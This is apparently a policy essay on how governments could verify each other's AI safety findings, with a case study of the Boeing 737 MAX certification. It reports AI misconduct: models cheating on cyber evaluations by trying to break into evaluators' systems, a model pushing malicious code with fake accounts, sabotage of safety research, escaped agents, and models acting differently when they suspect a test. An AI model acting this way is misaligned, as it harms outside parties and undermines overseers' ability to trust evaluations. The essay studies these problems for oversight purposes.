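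Institutes may also disagree about grading. A tester may use a second AI model to mark thousands of answers and then compare a sample with human marks. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes, jointly tested whether agents leak data during routine work. They explain that automated and human graders may be inconsistent because they interpret a task and its context differently. Two careful institutes reading the same transcript could disagree about whether an agent should have passed on a colleague's telephone number, for example, because the answer depends partly on what people in that office consider private.

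A capability finding also depends on how much computing testers let an agent use, which standard tests cap. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research showing that a higher cap changes an agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to advance. An institute with little money for computing could therefore find that a model fell below a dangerous level, while a richer one found that the same model reached it. A regulator that wanted a project to pass could also choose a low cap and report the result truthfully. A capability finding needs to state the cap, because testers abroad cannot repeat the test without it.

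Some models also cheat. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating. In one case, a configuration error had made the test impossible to solve, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. An institute that missed successful cheating would overstate what the model could do, and would disagree with an institute that noticed it.

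Chance matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of runs, a second institute that repeats the test 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing it. It would need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If it saw nothing in 50 runs, it would have no grounds for accusing the first institute of exaggeration.

A government can repeat capability tests on a model without anyone's permission if the developer has published the model's weights. UK AISI found that two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI also worked together to test Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models. Beijing could run its own tests on the open models and dispute the British result.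 But developers do not publish the internal models that do most to automate research, so a foreign tester would have to test those on the developer's premises or through a secure connection.

### Two examinations of one incident

UK AISI and Anthropic both examined an accident that happened during one of the institute's tests in July 2026. The institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute found no resulting harm. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) were both published on 23 October.

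UK AISI and Anthropic agree on the basic facts. UK AISI's *Incident Report* from August records 122 runs, ten of which included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic said that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The other run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute then tried to find out why the model had done it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary of earlier work that the model had been using just before it submitted the code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools. After about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and outside its task. After sixteen, it still went ahead with the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to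 attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A regulator that questioned the model would therefore have reached the opposite finding from one that watched it work. Both tests would have been easy to repeat, and each would probably have produced the same result again.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. Using different methods, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models it compared and that its successors were much better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

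Anthropic and the institute disagree about why the newer models improved. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. The institute says it cannot tell whether the cause was better training or better recognition of tests, since the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were being tested. The distinction matters for a safety finding because an improvement from training should carry over to ordinary work, while one from recognizing tests might not.

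Neither Järviniemi and colleagues nor Anthropic is well placed to settle the question. The researchers acknowledge that they lack information about how Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic has that information but also a commercial interest in the answer. A foreign reviewer would probably lack the information too, and have less goodwill from the company than the institute does.

Their agreement about the facts is also weaker evidence than it looks. A few researchers on each side read the same complete transcripts under agreed terms, and the two groups discussed their findings as they went. Both groups would have missed anything that wasn't in the transcripts. The institute is now sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for a third review.

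Missing records are a problem in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests, and found three break-ins to other people's systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious.

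Anthropic found the missing set because it had to prepare evidence for someone else, which is a good argument for outside audits even when the auditors find nothing themselves. But how much an audit can check depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report. An outsider in that position can check the developer's reasoning but not its facts. Anthropic could also veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions and they kept their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

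### When the model recognises the test

Repeating a test protects against careless or dishonest testers. It doesn't help if the model behaves differently whenever anyone tests it.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's work.

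Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the regulator will see about 4 violations per 1,000 runs. In ordinary work, where the model suspects nothing, there would be 100 per 1,000. A second country's institute would also see about 4, and both governments would consider the finding well confirmed even though it greatly understates the rate in ordinary work.

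That example assumes the worst. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may behave the same either way. A model can also behave worse in a test than it would in a real situation. In the British simulations, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, yet it attempted the attack in 32 percent. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. For both reasons, a reviewer can't simply mark down every good result.

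Even the measured rate at which a model recognises a test depends on how recognition is defined. Anthropic found that test awareness shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism seems fair, because a reviewer would need to know the size of the effect to correct the score.

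Testers can make their tests more realistic, but the models are good at noticing when they are being tested. In April the British institute put an open-source agent in one of its closed environments. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed part of the research timetable.

Evaluators can also look inside the model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, argues that external evaluators need this deeper access and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. But such access exposes the weights or something close to them, so the more a finding depends on the model's inner workings, the less likely the model's owner is to let foreign evaluators repeat it. Records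 of real work would be a useful alternative, since a model is less likely to treat real work as a test, but they also contain the company's secrets.

### How long a finding stays valid

Even a successful repeat describes the system only as it was that day, and a self-improvement project keeps changing it.

Test results can change a good deal from one model to the next, so a finding about one model can be a poor guide to related models. UK AISI tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which is directly relevant to projects in which models do research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes the methods and an early round on four models. Models often refused to help with safety research in earlier rounds, but Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never did. Neither of these two models began sabotage unprompted. When testers asked models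 to continue work in which sabotage had already started, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 percent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none.

Suppose a laboratory changes its system every week, and each change has a 2 percent chance of breaking a condition that the regulator has certified. The chance that the finding still holds after n weeks is:

0.98^n

At the assumed rate of harmful changes, the chance that a finding still holds is 77 percent after three months, 59 percent after six months and 35 percent after a year. To keep it above 90 percent, the regulator would have to test again every five weeks. If a foreign review began with a fresh finding and took ten weeks, there would be an 18 percent chance that the finding was out of date by the end. The true rate of harmful changes is unknown and surely varies, but the calculation shows why an annual certificate makes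 little sense here.

Testers would struggle to keep up with a five-week cycle. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and the rising cost of computing were putting pressure on evaluators. Accidents can also interrupt testing. After its accident, the British institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work. A laboratory that changed its system weekly would have produced about eight new versions between the August incident report and that announcement.

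A regulator could avoid some of this by approving a process instead of a model. A finding about one model remains true of a stored copy, but it doesn't cover the successor that the model is helping to build. Approval of a process would specify which changes the developer may make without asking, which tests it must run after each change, which results require a halt, and which records it must keep. Drug inspection works somewhat like this, since inspectors approve how a factory operates and do not test every tablet. Approving a process also suits the timing of the risks, which UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns are emerging earlier, during development itself.

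A foreign reviewer could check such a process by sampling. If the developer stores a copy of each weekly version, the reviewer can pick ten of the year's 52 at random and rerun the required tests. If five of the 52 failed the condition, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of them. But the developer would already have used the bad version, perhaps to write the code for the next five versions. Whoever designs the process also has to anticipate which kinds of change matter. If the rules require a new test only when the weights change, a developer can give the same model better tools or ten times as much computing power without triggering one.

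### What a foreign reviewer could repeat

A reviewer with a stored copy of the model, the same tools and enough computing power could repeat capability tests fairly well, although it would have to allow for chance and differences in grading. It could also repeat shutdown drills and the physical parts of a containment finding. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A second examiner could have discovered this in minutes by trying to load a web page.

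Another country could only audit the share of research that AI does, the number of past incidents, and whether the developer followed an approved process. These all concern events before its reviewers arrived, so it would depend on the logs. It could test whether the logs are consistent with one another and with the data centre's records of computing. It could also send its own staff to observe the laboratory for a few weeks and compare what they see with the logs.

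A foreign reviewer would still have to take three important matters largely on trust. The first is whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it detects no monitoring. The second is whether the containment is adequate against attacks the testers did not try. The third is whether managers would stop a promising project when the agreed warning sign appeared, since a real halt might lose them their lead in a way that an afternoon's drill would not. The regulator has seen more evidence on all three than the reviewer is likely to, so the reviewer would be relying on the regulator's candour as much as its competence.

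## Whether a regulator would rule against its own country's developers

A regulator with excellent staff may still approve a project that breaks its terms, because the developer matters to the country or a minister wants the work to continue. The more often this happens, the less a rival should trust the approval. Nobody has measured how often it happens with AI, so the numbers in the next few paragraphs are only illustrative.

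### What an approval is worth to a rival

Suppose a rival government thinks, before it hears from the regulator, that a project is 80 percent likely to keep to the agreed limits. Of 1,000 such projects, 800 would comply and 200 would not. The regulator approves 95 percent of the compliant projects, which is 760. The rival's confidence in an approved project should then be:

compliant projects approved ÷ all projects approved

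A strict regulator that approves 20 percent of the non-compliant projects lets 40 of them through, and confidence that an approved project complies rises to 760 ÷ 800, or 95 percent. A lenient regulator that approves 90 percent of them lets 180 through, and confidence rises only to 760 ÷ 940, or about 81 percent.

Suppose the rival also has its own check, which catches nine in ten violations and raises no false alarms. The check misses 18 of the lenient regulator's 180 bad approvals, so the rival's confidence rises to 760 ÷ 778, or about 98 percent. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the check, because a rival that used only the check would reach 800 ÷ 820, also about 98 percent.

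| What the rival has | Without its own check | With its own check |
|---|---|---|
| No national finding | 80% | 97.6% |
| Approval by the lenient regulator | 80.9% | 97.7% |
| Approval by the strict regulator | 95% | 99.5% |

The model makes several simplifications that could matter a great deal. It assumes the check is equally good at catching every violation. If the lenient regulator mainly approves violations that are hard to see, the check might catch only half of them, and confidence would be 89 percent. The model also holds the compliance rate fixed at 80 percent, although a developer that expects leniency has less reason to comply. If only 60 percent of projects complied, the rival would be about 61 percent confident after the lenient regulator's approval. The model also omits the false alarms that real checks raise, and it counts a late report and an escaped agent as the same kind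 of violation.

A rival can learn something about how strict a regulator is from how often it rejects projects. If a strict regulator rejects 20 percent of all projects and a lenient one rejects 6 percent, the strict one has only about a 1 percent chance of making 20 decisions without a rejection, compared with 29 percent for the lenient one. After five decisions the chances are 33 and 73 percent, so the absence of rejections is weak evidence, and an AI regulator may make only five decisions in its first years. Developers may also fix a fault before the regulator formally rejects anything, so a record without rejections doesn't prove that the regulator is lenient.

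### How the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities around the world long treated the FAA as the leading judge of whether an airliner was safe. In March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a 1960s airliner updated with larger engines. The plane included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the tail stabilizer. Boeing had designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to slow flight near a stall. The software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which air met the aircraft, so a fault in that sensor could activate it.

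Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. American law lets the FAA delegate such work to qualified people in the industry, and most aviation authorities do something similar. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the findings of a joint review by American and foreign authorities, describes how this worked at Boeing. About 1,500 people at the company acted on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five families of Boeing airliner. The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, and later handed over more. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself, but eventually delegated those too.

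The reviewers found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA, a problem the FAA office had already recorded after interviewing them. Employees with doubts first had to try to resolve them inside Boeing's unit, and had to file a summary of any conversation with FAA engineers. An AI company's staff could face similar pressure if a government relied on them to certify their employer's research.

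Closer supervision might have caught Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree in that time, which the pilot could easily overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The reviewers found no studies to support the guidance, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer.

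Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information was scattered across many documents and among groups that had little contact with one another. Boeing did not update some of the documents when it extended the software to slow flight. The reviewers believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They did not object to delegation if the regulator supervised it properly, and they did not find that the FAA had knowingly approved a dangerous aircraft. A foreign government that asked only whether FAA officials were honest would have missed this failure to share information.

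The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the American certificate the same month. Under its agreement with the United States, EASA was to concentrate on new features, difficult compliance questions and differences between the two sides' rules. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), its team therefore looked closely at the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to EASA as new or critical. EASA did some checking of its own, but chose what to check largely based on what the Americans had pointed out.

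### Two crashes and a joint review

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given false readings, and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the instructions for pilots but let the 737 MAX keep flying. EASA adopted the order the same day, so Europe continued to rely on the FAA after the first crash.

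An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The next day, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, while the FAA told foreign authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. Europe grounded the aircraft on 12 March, citing the similarity of the two accidents, and Canada and the United States did so on 13 March. China's decision turned out to be right on safety grounds, though some people could have dismissed it as political because China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competitor to the 737.

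The FAA then invited outsiders to examine its work. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the joint review. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, the European Union and Indonesia. The FAA members had not worked on certifying the 737 MAX. The team met for a total of four weeks over about five months and spent two of those weeks reading Boeing's certification records. Members did not have to agree on recommendations to submit them, so the FAA's members could not block criticism.

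This is an encouraging precedent for AI, because Chinese officials helped to review an American regulator's work on a leading American company. But the FAA kept some control over the review. The team could not examine the whole certification, and the FAA said it had not set up the review to inform its decision on returning the aircraft to service. The review also came only after two accidents had killed 346 people, and an AI regulator might not have a comparable chance to learn from accidents before another happens.

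### What Europe tested for itself

EASA told the FAA in April 2019 which parts of the 737 MAX it wanted to examine independently. About 20 EASA experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months. They reviewed the corrected MCAS, looked for similar weaknesses in the rest of the flight controls, audited Boeing and a supplier, and used EASA's own pilots for flight and simulator tests.

Their tests found problems that a paperwork review would probably have missed. In some simulated failures, the aircraft's behaviour differed from the results in Boeing's documents. A procedure for unreliable airspeed readings gave pilots too much to do at once, so Boeing had to rewrite it. EASA also prohibited the 737 MAX from flying a type of high-precision approach because tests of sensor failures did not fully meet its objective.

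The review also found that damage to a single bundle of wires could move the stabilizer without a command. The original certification should have eliminated this risk under the wiring rules. EASA had looked at how Boeing applied those rules in 2017, so both the first European review and the American one had missed the fault.

The FAA published its approval of the modified Boeing 737 Max on 20 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quotes EASA's head, Patrick Ky, as saying that the agency "did not rely on others" for its flight and simulator tests. This was nearly true, although EASA partly used other authorities' tests for one failure case because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to finish that work after the aircraft returned to service.

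EASA therefore still relied a good deal on the FAA, which remained the primary authority for the aircraft's design. EASA worked with it and with the Canadian and Brazilian authorities throughout. But Ky told the European Parliament that the agreement in place since 2011 had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in projects the FAA had approved, and that EASA would now take a more independent role. Europe had come to look less closely because years had passed without a known disaster, although that record was little evidence of how the FAA would handle a feature such as MCAS.

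### Where AI regulators get their evidence

The FAA could at least refuse Boeing a certificate. AI testers often have less power and depend even more on the companies they examine. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That is slightly too strong, since government institutes also test models, but they rely on developers for access to unreleased ones.

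California's law deliberately builds in this dependence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, explains that developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say. This is a reasonable start when officials know less than the companies, but the state will need people who can recognise when something is missing, and they come from a small pool. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that administers parts of the law. These moves don't show bias, but a foreign government would want rules on what such people may work on.

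The European Commission can demand information from a developer and has begun to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that the companies' voluntary disclosures about their escaped agents were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission refused to accept the developers' account as complete, as the FAA should have done more often with Boeing's. However, it learned of the incidents from the companies' own disclosures.

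China's Cyberspace Administration can delay a launch, so it has more leverage over a Chinese company than CAISI has over an American one. But the agency also starts from the company's own assessment, which may leave something out. A foreign reviewer should ask who wrote the evidence and which parts officials tested themselves, as the joint review did with the FAA.

### Governments that want their developers to win

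A regulator's independence from companies helps little if its government wants the same result as the companies. The American testing centre has a stake in the AI race by design. NIST said one purpose of the new testing agreements it announced in May 2026 was a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". ExecutiveGov reported that officials had renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

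The centre's leaders have little protection either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been doing both jobs. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Beijing could reasonably doubt that the centre would publish a finding that halted an American project while a Chinese one continued.

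The US government would have at least as much reason to doubt a Chinese finding. The Cyberspace Administration is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission, and the Chinese government has officially aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese officials have no obvious way to publish a conclusion that the leadership wants to suppress. American officials can resign and talk to reporters, as some did about the testing centre, and Congress can ask questions. These are real advantages, but they usually work after a decision has been made and don't help much with classified projects.

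The European Commission is also less neutral than it may appear. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who announced the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, is responsible for Europe's "technological sovereignty". That gives her a reason to be strict with American companies and perhaps a reason to be lenient with Mistral, a French AI developer. Similarly, EASA's tests of the 737 MAX don't show how strict it is with Airbus.

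A regulator might also be strict with most projects and lenient with the few that its government cares about. Suppose one project in ten is strategically important, and the regulator approves 20 percent of non-compliant ordinary projects and 90 percent of non-compliant strategic ones. With the other assumptions unchanged, a rival that looked at the overall record would be about 93 percent confident that an approved project complied, but it should be only 81 percent confident if the project is strategic. Nearly all advanced self-improvement projects would be strategic, so a good record with commercial chatbots would be poor evidence of how the regulator would treat them.

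### Findings that outsiders cannot read

Secrecy makes leniency harder to detect. The director of the US National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that combining these roles without outside validation weakens the system's credibility, because no one else with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors.

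These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and the developers do not pay them. Using them would make American findings more reliable for American officials. It would do less to persuade Beijing, because the centres' work depends on the US Defense Department and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

China's internet regulator publishes lists of the AI services it has registered but not the security assessments behind them. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Any of the three authorities could therefore reach a sound conclusion, and a rival country would have no way to check it.

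A government could keep a frank set of findings for itself, since it needs to know whether a project is dangerous, and a reassuring set for foreigners. A rival government should therefore ask to see the document on which the first government based its own decision, with the test records behind it, and to speak to the people who wrote it. The first government could still forge the document, but it would have to keep the forgery consistent with the logs, the computing records and several people's memories.

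### Signs that a regulator will act

The Commission's response to the escaped agents is the clearest recent sign that an AI regulator will confront powerful companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though that depends on the disputed research exemption.

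Both companies are American, so an investigation would show that the Commission can withstand their lobbying and perhaps their government's displeasure, but not that it would stop a European project that the French or German government considered essential.

In 2021 China's Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing service, days after Didi had sold shares in New York. A year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. Chinese regulators can clearly hurt a national champion. But the party leadership was then tightening its control over technology companies, so the case is weak evidence of what the regulator would do if the leadership wanted a project to go ahead.

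The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no power to reject a model, so its completed evaluations don't show whether it would reject one if it could. Better evidence would be a published finding that an important American project had failed a condition, after which the project paused and nobody at CAISI was fired. The same test could be applied to Chinese and EU regulators. A government could stage a single case to convince other countries, but a case that seriously harmed the developer would be hard to dismiss as staged, especially if the delay let a competitor catch up.

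### A state's own reasons to stop a project

The best argument for trusting a regulator is that its government would not want to lose control of an AI system either. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in California or Beijing might attack hospitals and banks in its own country first. A government that understood this would want its regulator to be strict, even without foreign pressure. Wagman's proposed pact between the United States and China relies on this shared interest.

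A rival government could put more trust in a national regulator's findings on containment than in its findings on limits that slow everyone down. A government endangers itself if it falsely finds that a laboratory has contained its agents, but it may gain a lead, at little immediate risk to itself, if it falsely reports that a project stayed within a computing limit.

Even on containment, a government may knowingly accept more risk than other countries would. Suppose a project would bring its own country 1 unit of benefit but has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that does 20 units of harm to that country and 80 to the rest of the world. The expected harm at home is 0.4 units, so the government gains by approving the project. The expected harm to everyone is 2 units, twice the benefit. The regulator could report the 2 percent risk honestly and the government could still go ahead. A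 race makes this worse, because the government may think a rival will run the same risk if it does not.

Self-interest also can't lead a regulator to act on a danger its officials don't know about. Americans flew on the 737 MAX, Boeing was one of the country's most valuable exporters, and the FAA's reputation depended on the aircraft. The United States therefore had strong reasons to find the fault in MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, before anyone died, but the FAA missed it because it had left too much of the examination to Boeing.

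## What the United States and China would demand of each other

A regulator can miss a danger even when its government badly wants to find it, so the United States and China would each have reason to check the other's approvals of AI projects. It is less clear how much checking each would allow. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to receive or accept the other's regulatory findings.

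### The talks so far

The talks date from a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a dialogue afterwards, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's commerce ministry said officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trade negotiators can get AI onto the leaders' agenda, but they are used to exchanging concessions, and a safety finding becomes useless if a government trades it for something else.

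President Trump played down the subject before he met Xi Jinping in Washington later that week. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", said that China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). The summit still produced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes both arrangements in two sentences.

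On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments still had not said who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

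Exchanging testing practices falls far short of accepting findings. If CAISI showed Chinese officials how it measures a model's hacking skills, they would know how to run the test, but not whether CAISI had run it properly on a particular American model or reported the true result. Still, each side would need to understand the other's methods before it could judge a finding, so the exchange is a sensible place to start. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers shared approaches to testing among the most valuable possible results of the talks, especially for tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control.

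Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no agreed safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that the leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In September, about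 20 countries had issued a declaration on AI that neither the United States nor China signed.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Trump and Xi were warm in public but did not settle the dispute over chips, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

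### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Chinese and foreign researchers have begun to study together what the two countries could check. The most direct attempt is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, which brings together AI scientists from China and the West. It draws on past cooperation to explore what joint verification could and could not do, and begins by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "humans stay in control" might become "the duty officer halted every agent within ten minutes in an unannounced drill".

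Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The first seems to rely on people who examine a project and its records, the second on mathematics or protected hardware that can show a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, and the third on the chips, networks and data centres themselves. They caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and work with officials and companies.

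People can inspect records as soon as a government lets them in, so the limit on this kind of oversight is mainly political. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, one technique for proof is ready to use at scale. The readiness of infrastructure varies more. Harack and colleagues judge that many AI agreements could be verified without speculative technology, but that some would need major investment first.

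There is some interest in verification in both countries. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's security studies centre in Beijing, argues for replicable third-party tests and for records that show whether anyone has altered them. Neither proposal is government policy, but similar requests from a Chinese scholar and American companies are more encouraging than either government's speeches.

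### A Chinese approval reaches Washington

Suppose the two governments agree that AI may do most of the research in a project if the project meets three conditions: the AI agents cannot reach outside networks, the project uses no more than 50,000 chips, and staff can halt all of it within ten minutes. China's regulator finds that a laboratory's project meets the conditions and approves it for six months. Washington must then decide whether to treat the project as permitted. If it does not, it may stop observing the limits itself.

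Wasil and colleagues group verification methods partly by whether the inspected country has to provide access. Washington could watch the building by satellite without Beijing's consent. It would need consent for everything else it wanted, and it would be sensible to ask for the least intrusive checks first.

American officials would begin by reading the Chinese regulator's published criteria to learn whether the two countries mean the same thing by the three conditions. If the Chinese rules defined an outside network as the public internet, for example, a project would pass even if its agents could reach the company's own cloud, which is connected to the internet. The officials could find this gap without visiting China. Publishing the criteria reveals little except which attacks the testers try, though that can matter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that even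 research on verification could become a guide for evaders.

Both countries have published general guidance on managing AI risks, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends such documents as a fairly safe topic for discussion. Neither country has published criteria for approving automated research. Beijing would also object that the American standard for dangerous cyber capabilities is classified.

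A regulator can have good criteria and fail to apply them, so Washington would next ask for the evidence file. In this example, the file records 200 attempts to break out of the contained environment. Three succeeded, the laboratory made repairs, and officials repeated the tests. The record of those three successes would reassure an American reader, since a regulator that wanted only to please would probably have left them out. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the EU, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, so Washington should also check who ran the tests.

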